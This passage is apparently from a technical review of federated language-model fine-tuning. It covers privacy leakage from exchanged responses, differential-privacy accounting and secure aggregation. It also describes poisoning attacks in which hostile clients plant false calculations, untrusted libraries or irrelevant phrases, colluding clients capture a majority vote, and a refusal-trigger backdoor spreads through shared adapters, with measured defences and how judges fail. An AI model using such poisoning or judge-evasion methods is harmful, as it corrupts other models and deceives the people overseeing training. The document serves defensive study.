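None of these preference and safety experiments has clients train on one another's responses to public prompts. MoR exchanges scores, FedBiscuit combines reward models, and the safety studies use server training, filters or fixed refusals. FedCoFiT does exchange responses, but its tests did not deliberately include conflicting preferences. PubSwap's gains on questions with known answers therefore don't establish whether exchanging responses would help with preferences or safety.

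If three of ten clients train on harmful answers, refusals from the other seven may still form the largest cluster of answers. But if every client has the same carelessly chosen data, as in Noh and Baek's experiment, the largest cluster may itself be harmful, so answers written by a trusted source are safer.

Researchers could test this directly by giving clients known, conflicting preferences and comparing public steps with and without exchange, using the same reward model in both runs. They would then score each client's model against that client's preferences, and measure unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals separately.

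## What the exchange reveals about private data and how a hostile client can abuse it

A client's answers to public questions can depend on the private records its model was trained on. Nayak and colleagues write that their clients' outputs on such questions "do not introduce additional privacy concerns", but they ran no experiment to test this.

How much the responses reveal depends on what the recipient already has. In PubSwap, a server that can read the clients' adapters can load one into the base model and query it freely, so the responses add little beyond a view of the model between synchronisations. They add much more if the protocol hides individual adapters from the server. They also add a lot for the other clients, which otherwise receive only the averaged adapter. In FedCoFiT, clients release only responses, so any leak during training must come through them.

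### What a server can infer from outputs on public data

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, measured such leaks for classifiers. They tested FedMD and two similar methods, DS-FL and Cronus, with ten clients that send logits or class probabilities for public examples. The attacker is the server, which follows the protocol and never sees a client's parameters, but chooses the public examples and analyses everything it receives. It needs no data resembling the client's.

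The first attack estimates how much of a client's private data belongs to each class. For a hospital, this would be its mix of diagnoses. A classifier trained mostly on cats and trucks gives those two classes too much probability even for pictures of horses, so the server averages the client's predictions over a balanced set of public examples and uses the result as its estimate. In DS-FL, with very uneven private data from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the estimate for the worst class was off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 57 for random guesses.

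In the second attack, membership inference, the server tries to determine whether a client trained on a particular record. It adds the record to the public set and compares the client's confidence on it with that of models that have not trained on it. The table shows the percentage of training records the server identified in DS-FL when it wrongly flagged 1% of other records. Random guessing would identify 1% of training records.

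| Private data | Clients' classes nearly balanced | Clients' classes very uneven |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 35.8 | 12.9 |
| CINIC-10 (images) | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Purchase (tabular data) | 5.9 | 5.0 |

The risk varies greatly between datasets, and even at the highest rate the server can't be sure about any one record. If it tested 10,000 records, of which the client had used 100, it would correctly flag about 36 of those and wrongly flag 99 others. The server must also already have a record to test it. But learning that a hospital trained on a known patient's record can be harmful in itself, for example if the training set contains only patients with one disease.

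The share of private records identified rose from 8.1% to 15.4% when clients made six passes over their private data per round instead of two. Clients could try to protect themselves by withholding outputs for any public example that is also in their private data. The server still identified more than 4% of training records from the client's outputs on other examples, compared with 20% to 22% in the main experiment.

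Shi and colleagues tested no language models, and these figures do not carry over directly to language models that exchange text. A sampled response contains far less information than a full set of logits. However, a PubSwap client sends eight responses to each question, which together give a rough estimate of its model's probabilities.

### Private text in the outputs of language models

Language models can also reproduce parts of their training text. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted training data from a federated model with straightforward generation methods. Larger models leaked more, and an attacker could extract more by following the shared model from round to round. Averaging the clients' parameters therefore doesn't reliably hide what each client contributed. In PubSwap, every client receives the shared model,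 so any of them could attempt this extraction even without an exchange of responses.

The exchange gives an attacker less freedom because clients answer only the agreed public prompts. Their answers are unlikely to reveal one patient's history when the prompt is about a common disease, but they might when the hospital has seen the disease in only three patients.

How much the responses leak also depends on the training method. FedCoFiT trains each client's model to reproduce the responses in its private data word for word. PubSwap's private steps reward correct answers and never train the model to reproduce the question, so its responses may leak less. However, a model often restates details of a case while reasoning about it, and GRPO reinforces that text when the final answer is correct. Neither method's published experiments measured leakage. A pilot could measure it by adding invented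 patients with distinctive details to one client's private data and searching that client's public responses for those details.

### FedCoFiT's privacy theorem

Abourayya and colleagues prove that responses can be safe to release if local training is differentially private, meaning that changing one private record barely changes the probability of any result. Their argument has three steps:

1. Whatever messages clients and server have exchanged so far, the client's local training in round q satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε_q and δ_q.
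2. The client writes its responses using only the trained adapter and the public prompts. Further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it returns to the private data. The responses therefore have the same ε_q and δ_q, and so does everything that the server computes from them.
3. Each round uses the private data again, so the losses add up. Over Q rounds, the guarantee is ε = Σ ε_q and δ = Σ δ_q.

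FedCoFiT's instruction-following experiments lasted three rounds. If each round had ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, basic composition, which adds these values across rounds, would give a total of ε = 6 and δ = 3 × 10⁻⁵. Ignoring δ, changing one record could then make an outcome up to e⁶ ≈ 403 times as probable, compared with e² ≈ 7.4 times after one round. Basic composition often overstates the privacy loss. If each round behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise, an exact calculation gives a total ε of about 3.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

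Once the adapter is differentially private, a client can use it to answer any number of public prompts without weakening the privacy guarantee.

An implementer could understate the privacy loss by leaving out some of the training sessions. In each FedCoFiT round, the client trains on its private data twice, once before it writes responses and again when it receives the pseudo-labels. The second session influences the next round's responses, so ε_q has to include it. If each session had ε = 2, the responses from three rounds would depend on five sessions, and basic composition would give ε = 10. Publishing the final model would add a sixth session.

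The theorem's guarantee also covers only single training examples. A patient with ten records in the training set could face a privacy loss of up to ten times ε, or 60 in the three-round example, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. A hospital should define all of a patient's records as one unit before it calculates the noise.

### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Abourayya and colleagues prove that FedCoFiT is compatible with differential privacy, but none of their experiments apply it, so how much it would reduce accuracy is unknown. The same is true of PubSwap.

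Shi and colleagues measured how much clipping gradients and adding noise degrades image classifiers. Ten clients trained this way with DS-FL, each on about 4,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Noise multiplier | ε | Accuracy | Training records identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 59.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.1 | Above 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | Above 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% |

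Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the strongest setting destroyed most of what the models had learned, and its ε was still far too high for a useful privacy guarantee. Khadem and colleagues' results at ε = 2 suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained language model may tolerate noise better.

A little noise stopped most of this attack but lowered accuracy by ten points. A stronger attack might still succeed, because an ε above 10,000 guarantees almost no privacy. The test is also weak evidence on whether noise hides a client's mix of classes, because the classes were nearly balanced and an attacker could have come close by guessing equal shares. Record-level privacy isn't meant to hide those proportions anyway.

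*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) groups private preference pairs into clusters and trains a small reward model for each, adding noise at both stages. A language model then writes several responses to each public prompt, and one of the reward models picks the best and the worst. Any number of models can train on the resulting pairs instead of the private records, without further privacy loss.

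At ε = 2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these synthetic pairs had a win rate of 56.5% on a dialogue benchmark, compared with 37.0% after training on the real pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the privacy protection, because the synthetic set also had different prompts and responses. The experiment was not federated, but each hospital could run the noisy stages on its own data and share only the results.

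### Why secure aggregation does not protect responses

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the clients' values without learning any individual value. Suppose two hospitals hold the numbers 5 and 8 and agree on a secret number, 37. One sends 5 + 37 = 42 and the other sends 8 − 37 = −29. The server adds them and gets 13, but neither message reveals a hospital's number. The same idea can protect adapters, because the server only needs their average.

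Logits are also numbers that a server can add. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SVAFD*, designed a secure protocol for them. Each client divides its logits into K slices, mixes them with random blocks and sends an encoded share to every other client in its group. The clients combine the shares they receive, and the server can decode only the combined result. For a weighted average, the protocol works if

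D + K + T ≤ N

where N is the number of clients in the group, D the number that may drop out, and T the number that may collude without learning another client's logits from the shares. With ten clients, two slices and protection against three colluding clients, up to five may drop out. No such protocol can protect a client if all the others collude, because they can subtract their own contributions from the published total.

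Secure aggregation does not work for responses, because adding texts together does not produce a useful text. The servers in FedCoFiT and PubSwap must both read individual responses to choose among them. In a PubSwap run of 360 steps with τ = 120 and a swap period of 2, secure aggregation could protect the three adapter uploads but not the 180 response exchanges. At eight questions per step and eight responses per question, each client sends 11,520 individual texts across those exchanges.

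Adding noise to the average has the same limitation. Suppose four hospitals want noise with a standard deviation of σ in the sum of their updates. If the server sees only the sum, each hospital can add noise with a standard deviation of σ/2, because the four variances add up to σ². A response from one hospital's model is protected only by that hospital's noise, which has half the intended standard deviation. Noise that the server adds after averaging doesn't protect the response until the client starts its next round from the averaged adapter.

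Clients as well as the server receive donor responses. Under the Balanced rule, a client that deliberately failed every question could collect up to four donor responses to each, or up to 4 × 8 × 180 = 5,760 in one run. The other hospitals cannot take these texts back, and removing the sender's name offers little protection when there are only three possible senders.

Each client therefore has to apply protection before a response leaves it. The only approach with a formal guarantee is to make all private training that influences the response differentially private. In PubSwap, that means every private step before each public step. Under basic composition, if each of the 180 private steps had ε = 2, the total would be 360, and keeping the total to 6 would allow only 0.033 per step. More exact accounting would allow more per step, but a client would still have to carry its privacy loss over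 from one exchange to the next. The public steps use no private records, so they add nothing to the total.

Clients can also withhold their wrong responses, because Balanced never passes these on and each client can check its own answers against the public answer key. A filter for names, dates and identification numbers is also worthwhile, although it would miss a patient who could be recognised from an unusual combination of symptoms.

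### Correct answers with harmful contents

A hostile client can also abuse the exchange by sending responses that change how other clients' models behave. Checking the final answer offers little protection because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if the answer is correct, training reinforces everything before it.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with four models that trained on one another's responses. One was hostile and gave responses with correct final answers but unwanted material. The honest models had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the effect on them within 100 training steps, averaged over five repetitions, along with the results of two defences.

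| Unwanted material | Effect on honest models without a defence | Check of token probabilities | Separate judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of responses | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false calculation | In about 90% of relevant responses | Did not stop it | Effect faded after about 50 steps |
| Use of an untrusted code library | In more than 50% of responses | Stopped it | Stopped it |
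| Needless length | Responses more than doubled in length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

These attacks also worked on models with three billion parameters, though most took longer. A penalty for moving away from the original model gave little protection. Withholding the answer key didn't help against the two attacks that Blagoev and colleagues tested without it, because the hostile client could estimate the correct answer by solving the question several times and taking the most common result. The attack failed when hostile responses made up only a very small part of each group.

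PubSwap's Balanced rule was not part of these experiments, and there are reasons to think it is vulnerable. If a share p of a group is correct, the combined weight of the correct responses in GRPO is

p · (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

This is largest when half the group is correct, the split that Balanced aims for. A hostile client can also look up the public answers and send eight "correct" responses to every question. It then supplies 8 of the 14 candidates if the honest donors have six correct responses between them, and 8 of 9 if they have only one. Its influence is therefore greatest on the questions that honest clients find hardest. But clients borrow less as they learn, so their exposure falls. The server could also limit each donor to one response per group.

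In the length attack, the hostile client selected the trained model's longest correct responses. An honest client that habitually writes long answers could push the others in the same direction without meaning to.

### How well the defences would work in practice

The check of token probabilities accepts a response only if each token is among the receiving model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, honest participants sampled only from their models' top 50 tokens, so their responses always passed when the receiving model was identical. PubSwap's clients sample from the whole vocabulary, and their models drift apart during a round. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the top 50, a response of 1,000 tokens fails the check about 63% of the time. The check would also tend to reject the unfamiliar solutions that make an exchange useful.

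The judge is a separate model with 14 billion parameters that sets a response's reward to zero if it finds irrelevant or false material. It accepted 1.5% of responses with a false calculation and 3.8% of those with an irrelevant phrase. But it also accepted only 74.8% of honest, high-quality solutions, so the clients would lose about a quarter of their best training material. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest solutions, but also 37% of the responses with the irrelevant phrase. When the 14-billion-parameter judge gave a verdict without written reasoning, it accepted 86% of the responses with that phrase. A federation therefore has to test its judge on both honest responses and those with false or irrelevant material.

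Blagoev and colleagues tried replacing the judge with the models in training, each judging the responses it received, but the models ended up accepting everything because nothing in their training rewarded them for rejecting a harmful response. They also did not test attackers that knew about a defence and tried to get past it. An obvious next attack is a response written to mislead the judge, which they leave to future work.

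### When hostile clients work together

FedCoFiT uses a majority rule instead of an answer key, and hostile clients can control it by forming the largest cluster of similar answers, even if they are a minority. Suppose three of ten clients are hostile and agree on a response, while the seven honest clients produce two pairs of similar answers and three isolated ones. The hostile cluster wins because it is the largest. A tie would also favour the hostile clients, because the server picks the tighter cluster and they can send nearly identical texts. Open-ended questions are most at risk, because honest answers to them vary most. Abourayya and colleagues did not test the rule against hostile clients.

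Filters that compare clients with one another can also exclude honest clients with unusual data. In SVAFD, each client averages its logits for each class, shares a compressed version of these averages and combines its logits with those of the most similar clients. This can exclude poisoned logits, but it could exclude those of the only hospital with experience of a rare disease. Wen and colleagues also assume that clients report their averages honestly, and their protocol covers class scores, not free text.

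Vetting responses is not enough for PubSwap, because hostile clients can also act through their adapters. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied 16 clients that exchanged adapters with their neighbours without a server. One client planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger; here, the model refused to answer. Clients that had never trained on a poisoned example then refused up to 78% of prompts with the trigger, compared with about 5% when there was no attacker. The attack had almost no visible effect for the first twelve rounds, so an early check could have missed it.

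The CHORUS defence tests how each adapter behaves. All clients that receive an adapter check how readily it copies an example of a refusal, then vote on whether to reject it. A second test looks for refusal phrases that the adapter seems to have memorised. Used alone, the first test missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second missed 8%, but together they missed none. Average attack success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and clients rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters.

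This is strong evidence for checking behaviour and combining several clients' findings. However, Biswas and colleagues assume that most of each client's neighbours are honest, and they tested only backdoors that cause refusals. The experiments described here also don't test PubSwap's setting, where a hostile client can influence both the exchanged responses and the averaged adapters.

### A checklist for a privacy review

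1. List every message that leaves a client, including adapters, responses, scores and statistics used to choose public prompts. For each one, record who can read it individually, who receives it later and how long they keep it.
2. Establish who chooses the public prompts. Fix the set before training if possible, and let clients inspect and refuse later additions, since a new prompt could be a test for a particular patient's record.
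3. State ε and δ for the whole run, and whether they protect one record or all of a patient's records. The total must cover every private training session that influences a response, as well as the release of the final model.
4. Confirm that protection takes effect before a response leaves its client. Do not count secure aggregation or noise in the averaged adapter as protection for responses.
5. Ask for accuracy with and without differential privacy, using the same model, data and number of steps, and reported separately for each client.
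6. Run membership tests and searches for invented records on the public responses and on the shared model. Repeat them late in training, because longer local training can increase leakage.
7. Keep wrong responses on the client where the exchange rule allows it, and remove direct identifiers from the rest.
8. Limit how many responses one client can contribute to a group, and set a maximum length suited to the task.
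9. Check the reasoning in exchanged responses as well as the final answer. Measure how many harmful responses the check accepts and how many honest ones it rejects.
10. Simulate one hostile client, then several that collude, and let them adapt to the defences. Continue the test for the full length of a normal run.
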